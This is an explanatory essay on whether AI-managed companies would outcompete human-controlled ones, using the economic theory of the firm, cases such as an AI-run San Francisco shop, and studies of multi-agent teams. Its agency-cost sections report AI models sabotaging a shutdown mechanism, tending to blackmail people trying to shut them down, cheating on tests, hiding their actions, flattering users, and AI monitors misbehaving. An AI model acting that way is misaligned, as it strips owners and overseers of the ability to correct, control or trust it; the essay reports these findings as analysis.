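# Would AI-managed companies outcompete human-controlled ones? The theory of the firm and the evidence

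## What is a firm, and when is it managed by AI?

An AI-managed firm is a business in which AI systems make both routine and strategic decisions without a human approving each one. In a human-controlled firm, people make the main decisions or can effectively overrule those made by AI, however much AI the firm uses. Either kind can have human owners. The theory of the firm, a long-standing field of economics, studies why companies exist, how large they grow and how far owners can rely on the people who run them. Economists developed it with human managers in mind. If some of the limits it describes arise because managers are human, a company that hands its decisions to AI might escape those limits and take business from companies that don't, but it might also lose whatever human judgement contributed.

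### Firms, and who decides in them

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, distinguished firms from markets by their use of authority instead of prices to direct resources. In a market, an input tends to move to where it earns more without anyone ordering it, but a worker inside a company changes departments because a manager orders it, regardless of prices. Coase explained this use of authority by the cost of using markets. The employment contract makes it possible because the employee agrees, in return for pay, to follow instructions within certain limits, and the contract need state only those limits. Coase acknowledged that the line between firm and market is blurred in practice. A department store, for example, can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it.

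A later account centres on the ownership of assets. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a published Nobel lecture, starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Suppose a power plant is built next to a coal mine and the plant's owner signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner may be within the contract in supplying high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce, and can charge the plant a high price for anything better. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, they could order low-ash coal and dismiss a mine manager who refused. The right to decide whatever contracts leave open is called a residual control right, and on Hart's account, owning an asset means holding that right.

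A firm is a set of assets under common ownership, where someone directs the work by authority instead of buying each piece of it.

Whoever runs a firm need not own it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a business decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the result and handing out rewards (monitoring). They group the first and third steps as management, and the second and fourth as control. The owner of a corner shop typically does all four with their own money at stake. In a large listed company, the shareholders own the firm, the board controls it and the executives manage it. Fama and Jensen argue that managers who do not bear the gains and losses of their decisions need somebody else to approve and check them. An AI manager has no money of its own at stake either,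 so their reasoning gives an owner grounds for wanting a separate controller over it, though the argument does not require that controller to be human.

Job titles and legal powers are a poor guide to who decides. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) draws on this distinction to discuss AI systems to which organisations delegate decisions. A board that signs every proposal unread has only formal authority. Owners can also lack real authority. Hart remarks that the power plant would gain little by buying the mine if the mine's manager were indispensable, because the manager could still demand a huge raise before changing the coal. An owner who could not run the business without one particular AI system would be in an equally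 weak position.

### A ladder of delegation

How much an AI system can do is separate from how much a company lets it decide. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades that permission on five levels. At the lowest level, an AI agent (a system that can take actions to carry out tasks, as well as answer questions) acts only when a person calls on it. At the middle level, it works through multi-step tasks while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse it. At the highest level, nicknamed "mind off", it holds delegated authority within set policies. Four levels are enough to grade a company as a whole.

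On the lowest step, AI is a tool. Manthan Jethwani, founder of Phaze AI, built what he calls an "AI CEO", a dashboard that scans sales leads, invoices, staff performance and content every morning and recommends what to do next. Seven specialist agents for departments such as sales, finance and personnel report to it. According to Financial Express' *'I built an AI CEO with 7 AI employees'*, the system executes a task only after a human has approved it. The company is therefore human-controlled, because the system proposes and implements decisions but Jethwani ratifies them.

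One step up, AI runs a single function. Amazon has tried out a system that moves warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, with the aim of saving up to seven million working hours a year, as Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* reports. This is almost exactly Coase's example, the worker who changes department on an order, except that software gives the order. Humans still decided what the warehouse was for and whether to use the system at all, and during the trial several managers asked engineers to switch it off because it ignored differences between individual workers. (Amazon replied that the complaints came from a few managers early in the test and do not describe the present system.)

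The next arrangement is an AI general manager under a human board or owner. The best-known case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco opened by the start-up Andon Labs in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna hires, chooses stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. Luna also handles the banking, the books and the shift rota. Coase distinguished management proper, which rearranges the resources a firm already has, from initiative, which means forecasting and making new contracts. Luna's job includes both, while Amazon's system does part of the first.

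On the top step no human makes decisions. Nobody seems to have built a clear example, and the nearest candidate is a legal proposal. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations" that AI would run. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* found that the text was more modest than the announcement. An "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee its operations, and administrators who used AI for decisions would still have to supervise the outcome. The measure was still a bill in late September, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). One of its drafters, the law professor Diego Duprat, said that automated companies already exist in some forms and pointed to supermarkets without cashiers. But replacing cashiers automates labour, and people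 can still choose the stock and prices. A fixed set of rules would not amount to an AI manager either. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that every corporation today relies on managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can compute beforehand. A firm on the top step would need AI that exercises that discretion.

Whether a firm is AI-managed or human-controlled depends on who has real authority over its main decisions. A firm is human-controlled if it uses AI as a tool or hands it one function, and AI-managed if no human makes decisions. A firm with an AI general manager under a human board counts as AI-managed if the board only sets goals and budgets, reads the results and keeps the right to replace the AI. Shareholders have much the same powers over a human chief executive, and they aren't considered to manage the company. The firm counts as human-controlled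 if the board approves the main decisions, or learns of them in time to stop them and has the knowledge and will to do so. If the board approves everything without reading it, the firm is still AI-managed.

Real businesses don't fit this test neatly. Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Yet *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the formal employer of the staff, and it has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour law. The shop is therefore AI-managed in its buying and pricing but partly human-controlled in its treatment of staff. HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff filled with AI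 agents, is human-controlled because Ratliff had an effective power to overrule them. The agents handled daily operations, and one held the title of co-chief executive alongside him. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) recounts that he shut the agents down after they took his joke about a company outing seriously and exchanged more than 150 messages planning it.

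### What it means to outcompete

We can test whether one firm outcompetes another using four measures. Unit cost is everything the firm spends divided by what it produces, at a given quality. For an AI-managed firm, that spending must include fees for the AI, the cost of its mistakes and the cost of any hours people spend stepping in when it fails. Growth is the rise in sales or market share. Return on capital is yearly profit divided by the money invested. Survival is the chance that the firm is still trading after a fixed period, such as five years.

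A firm can do well on one measure, such as growth, and badly on others, such as return on capital or survival. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2026, wants to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. It aims to double the firm's revenue within six months. Meeting that target would show growth, but a firm can double its revenue by selling below cost, which hurts its return on capital and its chances of survival. Survival can also mislead, because an owner who finds an experiment interesting may keep covering its losses.

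Fama and Jensen argue that the form of organisation that survives in a line of business is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. This holds "absent fiat", meaning when no authority has settled the matter by decree. On this view, low unit cost and a good return on capital lead to growth and survival as the market selects among firms. AI-managed firms therefore outcompete human-controlled ones if they produce the same thing at lower unit cost or earn more on their capital, and if they grow faster and last longer as a result.

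### The fair comparison

A human-controlled firm can buy the same AI as an AI-managed one. Comparing a company full of AI with a company without any mostly measures the value of AI, and is little evidence about who should make the final decisions.

The human-controlled rival may also look unlike a present-day corporation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sketches an "AI sandwich" in which humans set the aims, AI agents do the work at scale, and human experts check the output and accept liability for it. Such a firm loses most of its middle managers and may shrink to a single director with many agents. An AI-managed firm would gain no advantage over it by cutting the same layers of staff.

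The table sets out three firms that make the same product. The unit costs are invented, to show how the comparison works.

| | No AI | AI under human control | AI-managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | None | The best available | The same |
| Who proposes and carries out decisions | Humans | Mostly AI | AI |
| Who has the last word on main decisions | Humans | Humans | AI |
| Unit cost (invented) | $10.00 | $7.00 | $6.80 |

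Write *c*₀, *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ for the three unit costs, from left to right. The whole advantage of the AI-managed firm over the firm without AI then splits in two:

*c*₀ − *c*ₐ = (*c*₀ − *c*ₕ) + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)

The first bracket, $3.00 here, is the saving from using AI, which is open to any firm. The second, $0.20, is the saving from removing human decision rights. The AI-managed firm is 32 per cent cheaper than the firm without AI, but only about 3 per cent cheaper than its real rival, the human-controlled firm that uses AI. If mistakes that a human would have caught raise the AI-managed firm's unit cost to $7.30, it is still 27 per cent cheaper than the firm without AI but more expensive than its rival.

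The second bracket can be positive or negative because people who approve decisions stop some bad proposals, but they also draw salaries, cause delay and sometimes turn down good proposals. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open problems for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask, but do not answer, how much efficiency an economy gives up if humans must make the final decisions.

Single experiments seldom measure this second bracket. After about five months, Andon Market had taken in some $20,000, the AI alone had cost about as much, and a little over $60,000 of the starting $100,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Those are poor figures for a shop, but measuring what Luna's authority added or subtracted would require a matching shop in which a human manager used the same AI and made the final decisions.

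Economists trace the limits on firms to three sources, which suggest where a difference between AI-managed and human-controlled companies might come from. The first is the effort of coordinating the work of many people and machines. The second is that managers who spend other people's money may not serve the owners. Economists call the resulting losses, together with the expense of checking on managers, agency costs. The third is that a management can direct only so much activity well, an amount known as its managerial capacity.

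Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles that keep human firms from growing indefinitely seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI. That would help both AI-managed firms and human-controlled firms that use AI, since AI agents can coordinate work and check on one another with or without a human director. The old limits still apply to human-controlled firms mainly where a decision has to wait for a person.

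## Can AI remove the limits on how much one management can run?

A firm can buy more machines, rent more space and hire more staff, yet no single firm has taken over the economy. Canback, in *Limits of Firm Size*, quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that if size were a great advantage, smaller companies "would soon lose the unequal race and disappear". They survive, so growth must bring some disadvantage. Economists have often suspected that management is the cause, because it is the one input a firm seems unable to increase in step with the rest. AI might lift that limit, because software, unlike a person, can be copied.

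### Why management runs short

Nicholas Kaldor, in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934), split management into supervision and coordination. Supervision means seeing that people do what they agreed to do, and a firm can get more of it by hiring more supervisors. Coordination means deciding which resources go where, and revising those decisions as prices and demand change. Kaldor thought a growing firm could not keep adding to its supply of coordination, because a single brain has to weigh each decision against all the others. Enlarging the board doesn't help much, since every director still has to keep all the alternatives in mind. With coordination fixed, each addition to the firm yields less than the one before. Kaldor added that if tastes and technology stood still, there would be nothing left to coordinate and a firm could grow without bound.

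Edith Penrose, in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), argued that management limits how fast a firm can grow. Managers are useful partly because they have experience with their particular firm and colleagues, which outsiders lack. New managers gain this experience by working beside existing ones, who must take time away from the business to train them. Suppose two managers together can train one recruit every two years. A team of ten then becomes fifteen after two years, growing about 22 per cent a year. A firm that expands faster than this will soon have more activity than its managers can run. Once the recruits have settled in, they can train others, so Penrose saw no limit on how large a firm might eventually become.

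Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models firms in which the time of people who can solve hard problems is scarce. Workers handle common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who passes the hardest ones further up. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves 90 per cent of them, and each question takes a twentieth of a manager's day. The manager can answer 20 questions a day, enough for 200 workers. If workers learn to solve 95 per cent, the same manager can serve 400, and if each question also takes half as long, 800. AI could help workers solve more problems themselves, so that they ask less. It could also reduce the time each question takes, which would have the opposite effect, making it sensible to keep knowledge at the top and let workers ask.

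### Control loss and span of control

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed the limit on firm size to the chain of command. One person can supervise only so many others, so a growing firm adds layers, and at each layer a subordinate carries out only a share *a* of what the superior intended. After *k* handovers, *aᵏ* of the original intent remains. After five handovers, 59% remains if *a* is 0.90, and 95% if *a* is 0.99.

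A hypothetical example shows how this limits a firm's size. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and a front-line worker who follows the top's intent perfectly brings in 1.5 times their wage. A worker *k* handovers below the top then brings in 1.5 × *aᵏ* times their wage. Ignoring managers' pay, another layer is worth adding only while that multiple stays above 1.

| Share *a* kept at each handover | Intent left after five handovers | Most handovers that pay | Front-line workers |
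|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 7 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 40 | More than there are people |

A modest improvement in *a* therefore removes the limit. If *a* were 0.99, the firm would run out of people to hire long before loss of control limited its size.

*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) assumes that some people are better managers than others. The economy divides people into managers and employees accordingly. In an online thread, Garicano describes Lucas's firm as one manager plus the labour and capital that manager controls. A more talented manager makes all of that labour and capital more productive, and so can run a larger firm.

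A version with labour alone shows how strong the effect is. Let a manager of talent *x* with *n* workers produce *x·nᵍ*, where *g* lies between 0 and 1. The closer *g* is to 1, the less each worker suffers as the manager's attention spreads over more people. At a wage *w*, profit is *x·nᵍ* − *w·n*. The firm hires until the last worker adds exactly the wage, *g·x·nᵍ⁻¹* = *w*, which gives the best size:

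*n* = (*g·x*/*w*)^(1/(1−*g*))

Doubling talent multiplies size by 2^(1/(1−*g*)), which is 32 when *g* is 0.8 and 1,024 when *g* is 0.9. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, reached a similar result for firms with many layers, because talent at the top affects every layer below. Raising *g* can increase size even more. If *x* is five times the wage, raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the best size from 1,024 workers to about 3.4 million.

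AI managers will not necessarily run gigantic firms, because the wage in the formula can rise too. If every firm's *x* doubles at once, they all bid for the same workers until *w* has also doubled, and *n* returns to its original level. Between an AI-managed firm and a human-controlled one with the same AI, only the remaining gap in *x* or *g* affects their relative size. Even a small gap has an effect, since a firm whose *x* is 3 per cent higher than its rival's will be 16 per cent larger when *g* is 0.8 and 34 per cent larger when *g* is 0.9.

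### Thirty thousand copies of one chief executive

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case that firms can escape these limits in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. Patel was 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how firms made up of such AIs will work.

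Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and learns about the company through filtered reports and dashboards. An AI Sundar could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would plan every product, review every code change and handle all negotiations. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies had learned and send out new ones. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar, and could distil it into cheaper versions that each specialise in one job. Patel also expects copying whole firms to bring an evolutionary advantage. Each of these claims changes a different part of the models.

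| Claim | What it changes in the models | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Penrose's training time shrinks; Williamson's *a* rises because subordinates share the chief's judgement | A copy can quickly learn the facts of its own post |
| Merging | Kaldor's coordination stops being a fixed factor; reports reach the top intact | One system can absorb what thousands of copies learned |
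| Scaling | A firm can buy more of Lucas's talent *x* | More computing keeps improving business decisions |
| Distilling | Garicano's workers solve more problems themselves | The cheap versions keep the skill the job needs |
| Exchanging internal representations instead of words | *a* approaches 1 and a question to a manager costs almost nothing | Models can read one another's internal states |

Copying, the most familiar of the five, does the least to solve Kaldor's problem. Two copies of the same chief executive that spend a week on different negotiations will end up knowing different things, and somebody must still compare what they agreed to. More copies give the firm more supervision, which Kaldor thought it could always buy. Merging would give the firm more coordination, but Patel supports this mostly by analogy with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions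 of drivers. Those drivers all teach the software one skill, while a company's managers make decisions that compete for the same money and staff.

Patel qualifies his own argument. He suggests in a footnote that firms may want their AIs to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight. He does not expect one firm to take over the whole economy, since a very large firm's internal plans may drift away from market demand. He also thinks shareholders would struggle to judge an AI chief executive that knows far more than they do.

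### When more agents help

Nobody has tested a company with 30,000 AI managers, but researchers have tested small teams of AI agents. These teams face the same problems of dividing work, checking it and sharing what each member knows.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined up their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth was a hybrid that combined an orchestrator with some direct talk between agents. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same throughout, so the results show the effect of dividing up a fixed amount of work. A real firm that adds agents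 would normally buy more computing as well.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.32 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 0.34 | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.52 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.57 | −39% | −70% |

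The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks could not be divided this way. A lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages about three simple steps. Lucas's *g* therefore probably varies within a company. It would be high for market research and low for any process in which each step depends on the one before.

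Coordination also took more effort as teams grew. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with 27.7 for a team with an orchestrator and 44.3 for a hybrid team. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of rounds rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which implies about 157 rounds for a team of ten. They tried teams of up to nine, and with one of Google's models performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar in software development, where the computing used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. If rounds kept rising as Kim and colleagues' curve implies, a company could not run thousands of agents in one conversation. It would have to arrange them in layers, and every layer adds one of Williamson's handovers.

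Kim and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 cases on two of the benchmarks, but each case had only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

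Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, and its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as much text. They used small and mid-sized models, and their orchestrator planned without seeing a description of the database agent's tools. A human manager who didn't know what the staff could do would also manage badly, so some of the loss probably comes from this design rather than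 from using a team.

Many studies that favour teams compare them with a model that answers once. A fairer comparison lets the single model make as many calls as the team, answering several times and taking the majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies with 516 team configurations and found that teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below such baselines. In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five answers, without any discussion, 74.7 per cent.

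Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents can add information about the answer only when the agents hold different evidence. Even then, they have to pass the evidence on and understand it. When they all have the same evidence, the extra thinking may still help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the case for teams is strongest when agents differ in their permissions, models, sensors or checkable expertise. A company has plenty of such differences, since the agent that deals with a supplier learns things that the agent in the shop does not. Tests in which every agent reads the same question therefore probably understate what teams could do for a business. But giving agents different job titles doesn't by itself create these differences. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), a team of identical assistants was more accurate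 than a team of agents with specialist roles.

### What gets lost between agents

A long job can also justify using a team of agents, because a language model tends to make more mistakes as the text it has to keep track of grows. A single agent therefore has a limit like that of Kaldor's single brain. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh these mistakes against the information lost when one agent briefs the next. In their illustration, an agent reconciling a ledger gets about 1 per cent of entries wrong at first and 19 per cent by the hundredth, while each handover adds about a 2 per cent chance of failure. On those figures, one agent would get all hundred entries right about once in 50,000 attempts, while ten agents taking ten entries each would do so about once in eight.

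Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for a real model and predicted that a team that handed over every five entries would start to beat a single agent at around ten entries. Teams did beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 entries. The experiments included no shorter jobs, so they confirmed the teams' advantage on long jobs but did not show where it begins.

The handover itself can lose a great deal. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In each, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while a chain of eight agents played one round each, leaving the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. The rules could fit in a note that long, and agents that received a correct note nearly always won. Yet with all six models, the chain gained 19 to 48 per cent less from experience than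 the single agent did. After eight rounds, most chains had got about as far as a single agent did in four.

One of Liu's measurements roughly corresponds to Williamson's *a*. A rule stated correctly in one note was also stated correctly in the next 89 per cent of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 87 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. If no agent rediscovered a lost rule, five handovers at those rates would leave 56 and 50 per cent of the rules, a little worse than the 59 per cent for a human chain with *a* = 0.90. The comparison is rough because later agents did rediscover some rules.

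Liu also found a way to avoid most of the loss. When each new agent received the complete record of all earlier rounds, the chain did about as well as the agent that had played them all. Penrose's recruits needed years of working with their colleagues to reach that point. When the next agent received only a short note, but the agent writing it could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss in the worlds where they had lost most. Much of the loss in those worlds therefore came from writing each summary from the previous one. In an AI-run organisation, *a* depends partly on what the company stores and who may read it, although the records in these games were tiny compared with those of a business.

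In ordinary work, agents sometimes fail to pass on information they have. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 attempts to build AI tools in which an orchestrator delegated the coding to another agent. In 29 of them, the orchestrator had a detail that the coding agent needed but never passed it on. Among attempts to build a compliance review tool, those with this failure scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others.

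Organising AI agents differently might help. Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven forms of organisation. Hierarchies and committees did worse than a single agent, while agents that shared one memory did better, as did a system that changed its structure to suit the task. Liu built the costs of handovers into the simulation, so the ranking partly reflects those assumptions. In a small set of runs with commercial models, agents with shared memory produced slightly better work than a single agent (94 against 92 out of 100), but the single agent was far more efficient once Liu counted coordination costs.

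### Do newer models change this?

Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, and stronger models often need no team. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that a team that checked and repaired its own work raised the share of valid designs from 50 to 100 per cent with DeepSeek-V4, and from zero to 80 per cent with Qwen3-max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100 per cent alone, so a team had nothing to repair. But companies will also give stronger models harder work, where losses still occur. GPT-6 Astra lost almost nothing in game worlds that it could work out within two rounds. Its losses came in harder worlds, including many that weaker models could not learn at all. Yibo Liu concludes that a better model still incurs the loss, but on harder tasks.

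Patel's direct exchange of internal representations would be a bigger change than another generation of models. None of these experiments tested it, because their agents communicated in text, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing internal states could alter their results. If it worked between thousands of copies, *a* might come close to 1 and much of the overhead of communicating would disappear.

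An AI-managed firm and a human-controlled one can run the same agents in the same layers, and both will then lose the same information as reports move up. They differ in who receives the reports at the top. A human director cannot read the full record of a thousand agents and has to rely on summaries, often summaries of other summaries, which were the most damaging kind of handover in Liu's tests. An AI general manager can read much more of the record, though it too will make more mistakes as the record grows. Its advantage should be largest in decisions that depend on details scattered across the company, such as which of fifty products to drop when a shared supplier raises its prices, and very small in decisions where the relevant information fits on one page.

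## Would AI managers serve owners more faithfully than human ones?

If an AI general manager reads more of a company's records than any person could, it will know more about the company than the owners who are supposed to check on it. Human managers already have this advantage, and some use it to serve themselves. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors don't watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they would give their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that complaint and treats the problem as a cost that owners can, in principle, add up.

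### What unfaithful managers cost

Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making some decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not want. Agency costs have three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, through audits, budget limits or pay schemes. Bonding is what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, or on promising compensation for bad behaviour. The residual loss is the damage from the bad decisions that remain.

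Suppose a manager who owns 5 per cent of a company is considering a $1 million company jet that does nothing for the business but that the manager would enjoy as much as $100,000 in cash. The manager bears only $50,000 of the cost, so the manager buys the jet and the other owners lose $950,000. If audits costing $200,000 and a bond costing the manager $50,000 reduce the other owners' loss to $300,000, agency costs total $550,000. The owners may be right to stop there, since spending another $200,000 on audits would be wasteful if it prevented only $100,000 of extravagance. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling hold that a firm can be efficient even if it falls short of its highest possible value.

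By this arithmetic, an AI manager should be worse than any human because it owns none of the company, but it has no use for perks such as a corporate jet. But the residual loss includes losses from bad decisions whatever their motive, so an AI that misunderstands what the owners want can cost them as much as a greedy human.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that teamwork needs monitoring because a team's output doesn't reveal what each member put in. Suppose ten people share their output equally and one of them slacks off, saving $50 worth of effort but costing the team $100. The slacker loses only $10 and comes out $40 ahead. If all ten slack off, each loses $100 to save $50. Their solution was a monitor who can change anyone's contract and who keeps whatever is left after paying the others, which creates an incentive to watch closely. Jensen and Meckling thought this emphasis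 on teams too narrow, because a firm also has to check on suppliers, customers and lenders. An AI manager could monitor very well, but it lacks that incentive because it keeps none of the profit.

Monitoring can also do harm if it covers only part of the job. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose a plant manager has ten hours to divide between sales and maintenance. Each hour of sales brings in $100. Each of the first four hours of maintenance prevents $300 of future breakdowns, but nobody will trace that saving back to the manager. On a fixed salary, a manager who doesn't mind either task might spend six hours on sales and four on maintenance, which is worth $1,800. With a commission on sales, the manager spends all ten hours on sales, and the total falls to $1,000. Rewarding the measurable task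 draws effort away from the other, so a flat salary can be the better contract.

AI developers have a version of this problem. They improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do more of whatever earned a high score. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that narrow scores, such as user approval and the share of tasks completed, lead models to cheat on tests, hide what they are doing and flatter their users. Acemoglu would confine models to narrow jobs with carefully chosen measures, but running a company is a very broad job.

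### What owners could save

Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, but at least in theory, developers can design AI agents with no wish to avoid it. Owners would then have no reason to pay to monitor them for laziness. An AI manager also has no salary to negotiate and no career to protect by hiding a failed project. But its developer still charges a fee, and a company that depends on one system has to bargain with the supplier instead of a chief executive.

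The remaining monitoring should be cheaper. A company can store every message an AI manager sends and every order it gives, whereas a human manager's phone calls and lunches leave little trace. Testing is cheaper too, because owners can quickly run a copy of an AI manager through 30,000 trial decisions, which they can't do with a human candidate. If none of 30,000 independent trials goes wrong, owners can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, and the result holds for every copy of the system. This assumes that the AI behaves in trials as it would in business.

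Human-controlled firms would get much of this saving too. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise at every level of management, and a human-controlled firm that replaces its lazy regional managers with AI saves as much on them as an AI-managed firm does. The two kinds of firm differ in the agency costs of whoever holds the top job. Giving that job to an AI saves the owners the cost of perks such as the chief executive's jet, but it also removes a person who has money, a reputation and personal liberty to lose.

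### Gaps in the instructions

Hart's coal contract failed to mention ash, and an AI manager's instructions will leave something out too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that an AI's objective is an incomplete contract between the AI and its designers. Hadfield and Koh conclude from this that even an AI that is very good at optimising may not be optimising what its designers meant, which researchers call the alignment problem.

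Contracts between people have gaps as well, but shared norms fill most of them. An employee told to cut delivery costs knows not to do it by throwing parcels away. More general instructions require more of this knowledge to follow properly. An order to make $1 million leaves far more to infer than an order to buy more coffee when stocks fall below 20 kilos.

This objection has lost some of its force since 2019, because language models now learn from text that includes a great deal about what people find acceptable. It is less clear how reliably the models follow those standards. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that researchers had trained to write insecure computer code, which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A company that trains a model further on its own records might likewise change behavior it didn't mean to change.

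Owners can rewrite an AI's instructions whenever they notice a gap, while a human chief executive might want something in return for agreeing to a new contract. But rewriting the instructions only works if the AI accepts the change. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

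The usual ways of keeping managers honest are also poorly suited to an AI. Owners give human managers shares, threaten to dismiss them and rely on the criminal law to deter theft. These measures seem unlikely to motivate a system that spends no money and cannot go to prison. An AI also has nothing to pledge as a bond. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. Seizing the assets would compensate victims, but the threat would deter only an AI that minded losing them. A guarantee from the developer seems more promising, because it would give the developer a financial reason to prevent failures.

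Owners who understand less than their manager could ask another AI to read the logs for them, but they would then have to trust the second AI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share offer in October 2026, acknowledged that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved.

### The same mistake in a hundred branches

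In a chain with a hundred branches, human managers have a hundred different sets of weaknesses, while copies of one AI share a single set. Suppose each branch has a 1 per cent chance every year of a blunder that costs 10. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10 a year with either kind of manager, but the risks are very different.

| | Independent managers | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | 10 | 10 |
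| Chance of no loss at all | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing 50 or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the loss | About 10 | About 100 |

A company with reserves of 200 would almost never fail if its managers were independent. If they were identical copies, it would have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and a nearly 10 per cent chance over a decade. Until it failed, the company run by copies would look better run, because the copies would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, while independent managers would lose something in nearly two years out of three.

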